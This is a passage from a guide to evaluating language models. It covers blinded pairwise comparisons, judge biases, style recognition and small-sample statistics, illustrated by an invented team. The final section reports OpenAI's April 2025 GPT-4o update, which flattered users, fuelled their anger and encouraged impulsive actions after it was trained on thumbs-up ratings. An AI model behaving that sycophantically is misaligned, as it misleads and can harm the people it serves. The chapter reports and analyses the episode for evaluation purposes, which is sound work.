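To learn which notes readers prefer, the briefing-note team can run a blinded side-by-side, in which a judge compares two outputs without knowing which model wrote which. The registered plan doesn't include one, so the team adds a dated note describing it before anyone has compared the models. In this invented case, the judges are four colleagues in other departments who regularly receive the team's notes. They haven't heard about Tester 1's suspicion or spent days coding transcripts.

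### The procedure, step by step

1. Generate the outputs under equal settings. The team already has five runs of each of its 40 scripts on each model, so a program picks one run per model at random and pairs the two final notes. Nobody gets to choose the better-looking run.
2. Strip names and tell-tale formatting. A program deletes model names, greetings and closing offers of more help, then puts every note in the same font and heading style. A person doing this by hand might take more trouble over one model's text.
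3. Randomise left and right separately for each pair. If B always appeared on the right, a judge who leaned towards the right-hand note would seem to prefer B.
4. Give the key to someone who isn't judging. Tester 5 keeps the file that links each note to its model, and an online form shows the pairs to the judges. If Tester 5 handed them over in person, a remark or a pause could give something away.
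5. Record the preference and the reason before unblinding. Each judge reads the source document, the user's requests and the two notes, picks one, and writes a sentence or two explaining why. The form locks the answer before anyone opens the key.
6. Allow ties, with separate boxes for "both usable" and "neither usable". Without a tie option, judges have to invent a preference when they have none.
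7. Repeat some pairs. Each judge compares ten pairs and, a few days later, sees two of them again with the sides swapped. Only the first verdict counts towards the result. A judge who always picks the left-hand note will contradict the earlier verdict on every repeat.

The team's judges gave the same verdict on six of the eight repeated pairs. The two reversals suggest that some of the preferences were weak, so a narrow win should be interpreted cautiously.

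### GDPval, a comparison by professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used the same basic design at OpenAI on a much larger scale. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, wrote tasks based on their own work. One task is to make a stage plan for a touring band. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work and explained their ranking in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts compared each attempt with a human professional's work, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

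Agreement between experts was 71%, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. Two people picking winners by coin toss would reach 50%. So specialists who spend an hour on a comparison still disagree quite often, and the briefing-note team, with one judge per pair, should expect a second judge to reverse some of its verdicts.

In the original study, experts rated the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. A *GDPval* poster at a machine-learning conference in 2026 reported about 74% for the top model. By April 2026 the figure was 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). These percentages include ties, so they overstate how often experts preferred the model's work.

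The results table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published that July, gave scores on GDPval-AA instead. In this version, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gives models web access and a command line, then uses blind comparisons of their work to rate them on the Elo scale. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has a margin of about 26 points either way. A model with a ten-point Elo lead wins about 51% of the time, so the top three are practically level. The ratings compare models only with one another and don't show how far ahead of a human professional any of them is.

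Expert judges are expensive, so researchers have tried replacing them with language models. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a grader based on GPT-5, which agreed with experts 66% of the time, though less often when it graded the stronger OpenAI models. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reran GDPval tasks with an AI judge, masked identities and balanced positions. Three AI judges gave identical verdicts on 72% to 77% of comparisons. The two studies calculated agreement differently, so this range isn't directly comparable with the experts' 71%. Models can also agree because they share the same preferences.

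### Length and formatting

Hiding the models' names doesn't stop judges from responding to how an answer looks. *What Wins a Vote* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzes 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people choose between two anonymous models' answers. The model listed first won 49.94% of the time, so position made no detectable difference. But an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, after the researchers adjusted for other formatting and for which models were competing. When they also adjusted for length and language, the figure fell to 11%.

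If two models were otherwise evenly matched, 11% higher odds would raise one model's chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%. The effect on a single vote is small, but a model that formats heavily has this advantage in every vote. After the full adjustment, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places in the ranking. On the live website in July 2026, switching on a similar adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

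Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether adjusting the ranking for formatting made it more accurate by comparing the adjusted and unadjusted rankings with seven benchmarks that don't rely on votes. The adjusted ranking agreed slightly less well with all seven, although each difference was within the range of chance. Bold text may sway voters, or better models may also organise their answers better. We can't tell which from the votes alone, because nobody varied the formatting while keeping the content the same.

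Length raises a similar problem. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that winning answers were systematically longer and that models that judges preferred tended to score worse on safety. A long answer can look thorough without being safe. The briefing-note team therefore shouldn't let a side-by-side win offset a bad result on dropped instructions.

### How judges recognise a model

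Judges may also work out which model wrote a response. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from filenames but left the work itself unchanged, and they admit that experts might have guessed its origin. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Length is another clue, as is response speed in a live chat.

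In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this information remains in plain prose by giving language models a single text and asking who had written it. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for 98% of the stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The two models were right at most 35% of the time for models from eight other companies, and usually mistook Kimi K3 for Claude.

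Desai and colleagues tested only software, so human judges may be much worse at identifying an author from style. But the result is a serious problem for anyone who uses a language model as the judge, because deleting the names doesn't blind a judge that can recognise the author's style, and models often favour their own writing.

A team can test the blinding by asking human judges to guess which model produced each output. It should ask only after they have submitted every preference, because otherwise they may start looking for clues while they judge. In the invented case, Tester 5 sends the 40 pairs back and asks the judges which note in each pair came from A, the model that produced the notes they have been receiving all year, and how they could tell.

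The judges guess correctly for 28 pairs. Pure guessing would average 20, and would produce 28 or more less than 1% of the time, so the blinding has partly failed. Tester 5 then compares the guesses with the preferences:

| Guess | Preferred A | Preferred B | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (28 pairs) | 8 | 17 | 3 |
| Wrong (12 pairs) | 4 | 7 | 1 |

The judges preferred B's note whether or not they correctly guessed which model wrote it. Leaving out ties, they chose it in 17 of 25 pairs when they guessed right and in 7 of 11 when they guessed wrong. If they had simply voted for the model they believed was better, their preference should have reversed when they guessed wrong. That it didn't is mildly reassuring, though 11 pairs are very few.

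A high score on the guessing test doesn't always mean that a judge recognised the style. Someone who expects B to be worse may read two notes, dislike one and conclude that it's B's. If B really is worse, that guess will usually be right even if the judge had no other clue. Judges should therefore also give the reason for each guess, to help distinguish those who recognised a model's style ("it always ends with a summary") from those who guessed from quality ("it was the weaker one").

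### When style is part of the quality

Stripping out more style makes blinding stronger, but it can also remove what people care about. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that it was colder than the older GPT-4o. An anonymous developer built a website where people could compare the two blind. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* reports that the developer told both models to answer briefly and without formatting, because otherwise it was too easy to tell them apart. A slight majority of the users who posted their results preferred GPT-5.

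Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations, compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 without removing their differences in style. It had 490 paid evaluators judge 850 conversations on subjects such as personal advice and venting, with the labels randomised each time. The evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and called the other 9% ties.

The two tests differed in too many ways to show that style caused their opposite results. The website's users chose whether to post their scores, and Surge AI picked subjects where personality matters. But a test that forces both models to be brief and plain is a poor way to check a complaint about warmth, because it removes much of what the users said they missed.

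A sensible rule is to strip whatever the team's own workflow would strip. If the team always pastes its notes into a house template, readers never see the model's fonts and headings, so the comparison can leave them out. Length should stay as it is, because readers will have to read every word. If the team sends notes out as the model formats them, it could run the comparison twice with different judges, once in plain text and once with the model's formatting. A preference that appears only in the formatted version comes from the presentation, and the team can then decide whether its readers are right to care about it.

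### Can anyone tell the difference?

Audio engineers and food scientists often check whether people can tell two things apart before asking which one they prefer. In an ABX test, a listener hears recordings A and B, then hears X, which is one of the two chosen at random, and says which one it is. Someone who hears no difference will be right half the time. With 12 trials, a listener needs at least 10 correct answers for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

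In a triangle test, a taster gets three samples, two of them the same product, and picks the odd one out. Guessing succeeds one time in three, so fewer correct answers are needed than in a choice between two options. With 12 answers, the minimum at the 5% level is 8 correct, because if nobody can taste any difference, the chance of 8 or more is 1.9%, while the chance of 7 or more is 6.6%.

Both designs need a change for language models. In an audio ABX test, X can be an exact copy of A or B, but with text a judge could simply match the words. X therefore has to be a new output from one of the two models, and the judge decides which model's style it resembles. This makes ABX a good way to find out how recognisable two models are before a blinded comparison starts.

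The triangle test suits the briefing-note team well because the team has several runs of every script. A judge could read two notes by A and one by B, all from the same script, and pick the odd one out. The two notes by A will also differ from each other, so the judge can succeed only if the models differ by more than the ordinary variation between runs. The team should use two notes by B and one by A half the time, and vary the position of the odd one.

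If the judges get 5 out of 12 right, barely more than the 4 expected from guessing, the team has little reason to expect strong preferences about ordinary notes. But it can't conclude that the models are equally good. For example, if B drops an instruction in one conversation out of ten and A never does, most triangles won't contain a lapse. A high score doesn't prove that one model is better either, since judges may be picking out B by its headings alone, and that difference may not matter.

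### The sign test

In the invented comparison, the judges prefer B's note in 24 of the 40 pairs and A's in 12, and call four pairs ties. The sign test is a simple way to ask whether a split like this could be luck. It leaves out the ties, which leaves 36 pairs, and assumes that each judge was equally likely to choose either model. The probability of 24 or more choices for B is then the same as that of 24 or more heads in 36 tosses of a fair coin:

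P(24 or more) = [C(36,24) + C(36,25) + … + C(36,36)] / 2³⁶ = 0.033

C(36,24) is the number of ways to choose 24 pairs out of 36. The team had no firm view about which model readers would prefer, so it also has to count equally lopsided results in favour of A, which doubles the figure to a two-sided p-value of 0.065.

If readers had no overall preference, a split at least this uneven would turn up about 6.5% of the time. This isn't the probability that the two models are equally good. The result is just above the conventional 5% threshold. If one judge had chosen B instead of A in a single pair, the split would have been 25 to 11 and the p-value 0.029. Two of the eight repeated pairs got a different verdict the second time, so the team would be unwise to treat 0.05 as a strict cutoff.

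The same arithmetic can be used to check other people's results. Surge AI described its 48% to 43% result as a clear preference for GPT-4o. Out of 850 conversations, that is roughly 408 against 366, and the sign test gives a p-value of about 0.14, which is weaker evidence than the briefing-note team has from 40 pairs. Larger tests make small differences easier to detect, but 850 conversations are still too few to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points.

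Because the sign test ignores ties, a 24-to-12 result gives the same p-value whether there were four ties or 400. With 400 ties, readers would rarely care which model the team used. The test also treats slight and strong preferences alike. It assumes the pairs are independent, which is doubtful if one judge with unusual taste decides a quarter of them. The team should therefore report each judge's wins, losses and ties along with the p-value.

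### What the written reasons add

A tally of 24 to 12 leaves out most of what the judges noticed. In the invented case, judges explained many of their choices for B by saying that its notes reach the main point sooner. For 5 of the 12 choices for A, they said that B's note broke one of the user's instructions. These reasons explain how Tester 1 could be right about the lapses even though most readers prefer B. Two people can sort the reasons into categories, as they did with the failure notes, before they see which model each reason refers to.

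The reasons judges give can also show that they wanted different things. One of Surge AI's evaluators praised GPT-5 for its logical, useful advice but felt that it had missed the vulnerability behind the request. Another wanted practical help and disliked GPT-4o's emotional padding. Some evaluators objected to bullet points in a sensitive conversation, so formatting that is associated with winning votes on average can still be wrong for a particular reader.

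In GDPval, the experts' reasons led to a simple improvement that the win rate alone would not have suggested. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted these reasons and found that Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't followed instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. They then wrote a prompt that made GPT-5 check its files before submitting them. The prompt eliminated the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points.

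A judge's stated reason may still be wrong, as with the shoppers who didn't know that position had influenced their choice of stockings. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat professionals on 14% of GDPval's plain-text tasks but 48% of its slide presentations. It suggests that the look of the work may have influenced the graders. That is possible, but Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the text tasks also came from different occupations. An expert swayed by attractive slides might sincerely have written that the analysis was clearer.

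Preferences also don't show how bad the losing work was. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate GPT-5's losing work. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", while about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". A team that can't tolerate a catastrophic note should ask its judges whether each note is usable, as well as which is better.

### Long conversations and agents

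Blinded comparisons are easiest when each model produces one finished text. GDPval gives each model a complete request and grades the result, so it doesn't test whether the model can find out what the client wants. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. A model that asked a good question about that context would be more useful, but a judge who sees only the finished work can't see the question.

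In compar:IA's votes, bold text was less strongly associated with winning in longer conversations. In an analysis of formatting alone, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning after a single user message, but only 7% higher odds after two or more. Readers may care less about appearance once they have worked with a model for a while, but Zilinskas and colleagues warn that users chose whether to continue, so the longer conversations may have involved different people or problems.

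Fixed scripts make longer sessions easier to compare. *UserSWE* (2026) describes a test in which 11 coding agents faced the same 72 tasks and the same planned sequence of user behaviour. A score for the multi-turn sessions distinguished 17 of the 55 possible pairs of agents, whereas success on the first turn distinguished only five. The extra turns may not fully explain the difference, because a simple measure of whether the agent ever solved the task also distinguished only five.

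Blinding gets harder as the record gets longer. An agent's transcript shows which tools it uses, how it reports progress and how it reacts to errors, any of which can identify it. The simplest remedy is to show judges only the finished work, as the briefing-note team does, but then they can't see problems along the way, such as a user having to repeat an instruction three times.

If judges need the whole record, they can read it with the names and interface removed and answer one question at a time, such as which agent followed instructions better. *AgentLens* (2026) uses an AI judge in this way for coding agents, and checks whether the verdict changes when the order of the two records is reversed. The judge rates only the difference between the agents, so two agents that fail identically get a tie. Even people who can run the resulting software may struggle to choose. *How Many Human Judgments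 Are Enough* (2026) reports near-ties in 41% of cases on BigCodeArena, where voters compare working programs over several turns, compared with 17.6% on the general website Chatbot Arena.

Reading a saved conversation is also different from having one. A reader doesn't lose time to a slow reply, learn to phrase requests differently or stop trusting a model after a morning of poor replies. To study these effects blind, the briefing-note team could put both models behind one plain chat window, call them P and Q, and hold back every reply for the same length of time. Each tester would use each model for a week, in random order, and keep the diary described earlier.

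The names have to stay the same all week, because otherwise nobody could come to trust or distrust P. But a week is also long enough for Tester 1 to notice a familiar turn of phrase and guess which model is behind it. The team should ask for a guess at the end of both the first day and the week, so that it knows how many diary entries came from someone who thought they knew the model.

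## What a small number of tests can show

The briefing-note team has coded its registered test. In this invented result, B dropped an instruction in 36 of its 200 conversations (18%) and A in 16 of its 200 (8%). The gap of 10 percentage points matches the difference the team had specified in its plan as large enough to matter. But a different set of 40 scripts would have given different counts, and the team needs to know how different they could have been.

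Most hands-on tests are much smaller than this one, and the arithmetic is easiest to follow when there are no failures at all.

### Zero failures in 30 runs

Suppose that in 30 conversations B never attributed a quotation to the wrong person. B might still make this mistake. If it did so in 5% of conversations, the chance of seeing no cases in 30 would be 0.95³⁰, or 21%. At a true rate of 10%, the chance would be 4%.

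To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves open, the team can look for the rate, p, at which 30 clean runs would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05

If 30 test runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 9.5%. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of runs, which gives 10%. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read that a new operation had caused no complications. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure.

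The rule applies only when the runs are independent and resemble the work the team cares about. Thirty conversations about bus fares with no failures are weak evidence that a model can reliably write notes summarising a court case.

### Intervals for small counts

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that should capture the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The usual method relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve:

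rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / number of runs)

A had 30 of the 60 exploratory conversations and dropped an instruction in 3 of them. The formula gives 10% plus or minus 10.7 points, so the interval starts below zero. If A had dropped none, the formula would give 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that 30 runs are enough to show the failure never happens.

Three other methods avoid this. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval extends the reasoning behind the rule of three to any count. It excludes only rates at which a count as low as the one observed, or as high, would have less than a 2.5% chance. The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but calculates its width from each possible true rate instead of from the observed rate. A Bayesian interval starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. If every rate was equally plausible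 beforehand, k failures in n runs give a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, and the interval is its middle 95%.

| Method | 0 of 30 | 3 of 30 (A) | 7 of 30 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −0.7% to 20.7% | 8.2% to 38.5% |
| Exact | 0% to 11.6% | 2.1% to 26.5% | 9.9% to 42.3% |
| Wilson | 0% to 11.4% | 3.5% to 25.6% | 11.8% to 40.9% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.1% to 11.2% | 3.6% to 25.8% | 11.9% to 41.1% |

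The exact upper limit for zero failures is higher here than the earlier 9.5% because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% error at each end, whereas the rule of three allows the full 5% at the upper end.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the normal approximation for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on evaluations with few questions. They drew 100 true success rates at random and simulated 200 evaluations at each rate, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, were also too narrow. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95%, and exact intervals were wider than necessary.

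The simulation favoured the Bayesian method somewhat, because the true rates came from the uniform distribution that the method assumed. When Bowyer and colleagues changed that distribution, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than those based on the normal approximation. They don't dispute that the approximation works with thousands of questions.

The choice of prior matters most when there are no failures. With a uniform prior, 30 runs without a failure give a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 9.2%. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice that gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%, the limit is 6.2%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions, and recommends building real knowledge into the prior. That is hard for a team whose members already disagree about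 B. A Wilson interval doesn't require them to agree on a prior.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends Wilson intervals for single pass rates, after simulating evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 items. That is a sensible default, but a tester with ten clean runs can still use the exact calculation, which leaves open a true failure rate of up to 26% and so shows that more runs are needed.

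### Seven failures against three

In the exploratory conversations, B dropped an instruction in 7 of 30 and A in 3 of 30. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.30. This means that if the ten failures were assigned at random among the 60 conversations, 30 for each model, the split would be at least as uneven as seven to three, in either direction, about 30% of the time. The estimated gap is 13 percentage points in A's favour, but a reasonable interval runs from 6 points in B's favour to 32 in A's.

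A Bayesian calculation with uniform priors gives a 91% probability that B has the higher failure rate. That sounds much stronger than a p-value of 0.30, though both come from the same ten failures. Much of the difference arises because the p-value also counts splits in which A does worse. Counting only splits against B gives 0.15, compared with the 9% probability that A is the worse model. Fisher's test is also more conservative because, as Bowyer and colleagues point out, it matches a Bayesian analysis with priors weighted strongly against the conclusion.

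Neither calculation corrects for differences in how hard the testers pushed A and B. The conversations only gave the team a good reason to run the registered test. They also don't rule out the behavior in A, where the true rate could be as high as 26%.

### Repeated runs are not independent

For the registered test, the simplest calculation treats all 400 conversations as independent. With 200 runs per model, the normal approximation is good enough, and the standard error of the gap is:

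√(0.18 × 0.82 / 200 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 200) = 0.033

Multiplying by 1.96 gives 6.5 points, so the interval for the gap runs from 3.5 to 16.5 points.

That interval is too narrow, because five runs of the same script can all fail for the same reason. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that models' failures on maths problems clustered in a small subset of inputs. A fifth failure on the same script therefore adds less information than a first failure on a new script.

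The design effect measures how much this increases the variance, which is the square of the standard error:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of runs per script, and r is the correlation between runs of the same script. The value of r is 0 if such runs are no more alike than runs of different scripts, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. With five runs per script and an r of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The 200 runs give about as much information as 91 independent ones. The interval becomes √2.2, or 1.48, times as wide, and extends from 0.3 to 19.7 points.

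The result still narrowly favours A, but it depends heavily on r. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found a median r of 0.74. With that value, the team's interval would run from −3 to 23 points. But the team can estimate r from its own repeated runs, so it shouldn't borrow a figure from programming problems.

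Ignoring the grouping can also make a large difference in published evaluations. Miller reanalysed results from DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026), scores on a test of 100 maths problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. In the ten-template case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the right score only 51% of the time.

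The same formula applies to testers. If r is only 0.05 between diary entries by the same tester, Tester 1's 60 entries have a design effect of 3.95 and are equivalent to about 15 independent ones. Six testers are also too few to measure reliably how much testers differ. When Qiu drew programming tasks from only two software projects and estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole projects, the 95% intervals contained the correct score 53% of the time. Estimating r from earlier results worked much better.

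Clustering also weakens the rule of three. If the 30 clean runs were six scripts run five times each, with an r of 0.3, they would provide about as much information as 14 independent runs and could not rule out a true rate as high as 20%.

### Comparing the models script by script

The interval of 0.3 to 19.7 points treats the two models' scripts as separate samples, but both models ran the same 40. If a script is hard for both, it raises both failure rates, and subtracting one from the other removes that shared difficulty. Miller gives the formula:

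standard error of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × c × SE_A × SE_B)

SE_A and SE_B are the two models' standard errors, and c is the correlation between their results across scripts. After adjusting for repeated runs, the standard errors are 2.8 points for A and 4.0 for B. If c is 0.4, the standard error of the gap falls from 4.9 points to 3.9, and the interval narrows to between 2.4 and 17.6 points. If the scripts that are hard for A are no harder than average for B, c is near zero and pairing does not narrow the interval. A negative c would widen it.

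With the full results, the team doesn't have to assume a value for r or c. It subtracts A's failure rate from B's on each script, takes the standard deviation of the 40 differences, and divides by √40. The resulting standard error accounts for both the repeated runs and the pairing. Bowyer and colleagues found that normal intervals for paired comparisons are also too narrow in small samples. The team should therefore replace 1.96 with 2.02, the value from the t-distribution for 40 differences, and still treat the edges of the interval as approximate.

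### Failures nobody has seen yet

An interval for dropped instructions doesn't cover kinds of failure that haven't turned up yet. The saturation rules described earlier determine when a team stops looking for new categories, but they don't measure how likely the next failure is to need one. The Good–Turing method, which I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates that probability. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes the estimate as the share of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once.

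Three of the team's 24 failure notes, including the one about a wrong figure, are each the only note in their category. The estimate is therefore 3/24, which means that if testing continued in the same way, roughly one new note in eight would describe a kind of failure that isn't in the codebook. At 24 notes per 60 conversations, that is about one new kind in every 20 conversations.

A category seen only once could easily have been missed, so if the tests found many of these, they probably missed many similar ones.

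With so few notes, the estimate is very rough. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) warns of the method's extremely high variance. One more note would lower the estimate to 2/25, or 8%, if it described a second wrong figure, or raise it to 4/25, or 16%, if it described something new. The estimate also depends on how finely the coders divide the failures, since splitting "unsupported claim" into five narrower categories would create more categories that appear only once. It can't be used to predict how serious the missing failures are.

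Stronger guarantees require far more testing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents an upper limit on the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure. The researchers tested it on records of real coding-agent sessions, with failures sorted into 538 categories. Even with perfect labels, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to bring the limit below 10%. Coarser categories would have required fewer sessions, but the briefing-note team has only 60 conversations and can't give this kind of guarantee.

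### Stopping when the result looks good

All of the p-values and confidence intervals above assume that the results didn't influence when the testing ended. Suppose A and B are equally good, and the team checks for a difference after every eight scripts and stops at the first p-value below 0.05. By the end of 40 scripts, it has had five chances to be misled, and the probability of a false alarm has risen from 5% to about 14%. (It isn't five times as high because each check includes the data from the earlier ones.)

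A sequential plan lets testers look early without this penalty. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to AI evaluations. Testers fix the number of checks beforehand and use a stricter threshold at each one to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. With five checks, the p-value has to fall below about 0.016. This threshold rejects some results that a single test at the end would accept, such as the team's unpaired comparison, which has a p-value of about 0.04.

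Testers can also plan to stop once the interval is narrow enough, or once a difference that matters has become unlikely. In Arviv and colleagues' data on 206 models that handle images and text, stopping when a score was known to within 2.5 points saved 80% of the work. They started with 600 examples and added 100 at a time, so a team with 40 scripts shouldn't expect similar savings. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that telling two closely matched models apart may take almost the whole benchmark.

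Some tests let testers check after every result and stop at any point without raising the false-alarm rate above its set limit. Statisticians call these tests "anytime valid", and *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) notes that betting is one way to build one. The team could start with one imaginary pound and bet half its money on B doing worse each time a script separates the models. The money grows by half if B did worse and shrinks by half if A did. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the bet is fair, and the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20. The team can therefore stop as soon as it has £20 and conclude that B tends to do worse.

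B would have to do worse on eight separating scripts in a row to reach that threshold, because 1.5⁷ is only 17.1 and 1.5⁸ is 25.6. A one-sided sign test with a sample size fixed in advance would require only five.

### More prompts, more runs or more testers

Miller gives a formula for choosing the number of prompts before a test begins. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, it is:

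number of scripts = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the script differences / gap²

With an r of 0.3 and a c of 0.4, the variance of the differences between the team's models is about 0.061, so detecting a gap of 10 points takes 48 scripts. With 40 scripts, the team had about a 73% chance of detecting a true gap of that size. Detecting a gap of 5 points would take about 190 scripts, because halving the gap quadruples the number needed.

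More scripts usually help more than more runs. The table shows how wide the team's interval would be under different designs, without pairing and with an r of 0.3:

| Scripts | Runs of each script per model | Total runs per model | Interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 200 | ±9.7 points |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | ±8.9 points |
| 40 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ±8.0 points |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | ±6.8 points |
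| 200 | 1 | 200 | ±6.5 points |

Running 200 scripts once each would give a narrower interval than running 40 scripts any number of times. Zhou and colleagues found even less benefit from repetition on their programming problems. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval for a typical model's score by only 14%, because models got the same result, pass or fail, on all five attempts at about 80% of the problems.

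But scripts take time to write. Zhou and colleagues calculate the best number of runs per prompt for estimating a single model's score:

√(variation between runs / variation between prompts × cost of a prompt / cost of a run)

With an r of 0.3, the first ratio is 0.7/0.3, or 2.3. If writing a script takes the team ten times as long as running and coding one conversation, the best number of runs per prompt is √(2.3 × 10), or about five, which is what the team chose. If the two take equally long, it is one or two. Zhou and colleagues suggest a pilot with two or three runs per prompt, since the team can't tell from a single run how much of the variation comes from the model's inconsistency. Repeats are also more useful to a team that will use the same few prompts every week and doesn't need to generalise to others.

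Extra testers help in a different way from extra scripts, because more scripts by the same person won't remove that person's habits. Extra judges help for the same reason. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines* (2026), the choice of AI judge usually caused more of the variation than repeated runs did. People who rate outputs have consistent habits too. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for these habits, the best number of raters per item on one dataset rose from 40 to 100. Few teams could afford that many, but the finding is a reason to be cautious about results that rest on one or two judges.

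With another week, the briefing-note team would learn more from 40 new scripts, ideally written by people outside the original six, than from rerunning the old ones. It would have to register the new scripts as a separate test. Adding them to the first test because that test's interval came so close to zero would be another way of deciding when to stop based on the results.

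## Using testers' findings in a decision

The briefing-note team found that readers lean towards B's notes, but that B drops instructions more often. Someone has to weigh these findings and decide whether to use B. OpenAI faced a similar conflict over an update to ChatGPT in April 2025, and later explained how it decided.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had first run automated tests of skills and behaviour, run safety tests, asked experienced staff to spend time with the model, and tried it on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The automated tests generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the update, but some of the experienced staff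 said the model "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI released the new version anyway because users had responded well to it. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, April 27, the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version.

The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please users also did well in the trial. OpenAI says only that its A/B tests lacked the right signals, but the overlap suggests that the trial was not an independent check. The automated tests didn't measure sycophancy, so their good results couldn't resolve the testers' doubts either.

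Accounts differ on how clearly the testers raised sycophancy. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the reporters that the team had found the update off, and three employees said it had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Dated session sheets would settle whether the discussion never reached the decision-makers as a named problem or OpenAI's account understates what they knew.

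### What hindsight may add

The programmer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule its vibe checks. That judgment is easier to make once the outcome of the release is known. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and outsiders don't know how many of them felt off to someone but caused no trouble. The company also hasn't said how many testers had doubts about this update.

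Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. When testers are uneasy about an update, the chance that it is faulty is then 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.27), or 23%. That is more than double the starting rate, but a company that blocked every such update would hold back more than three sound ones for each faulty one. If the real figures are similar to these, a vague doubt justifies delaying the update while someone runs a test aimed at that doubt.

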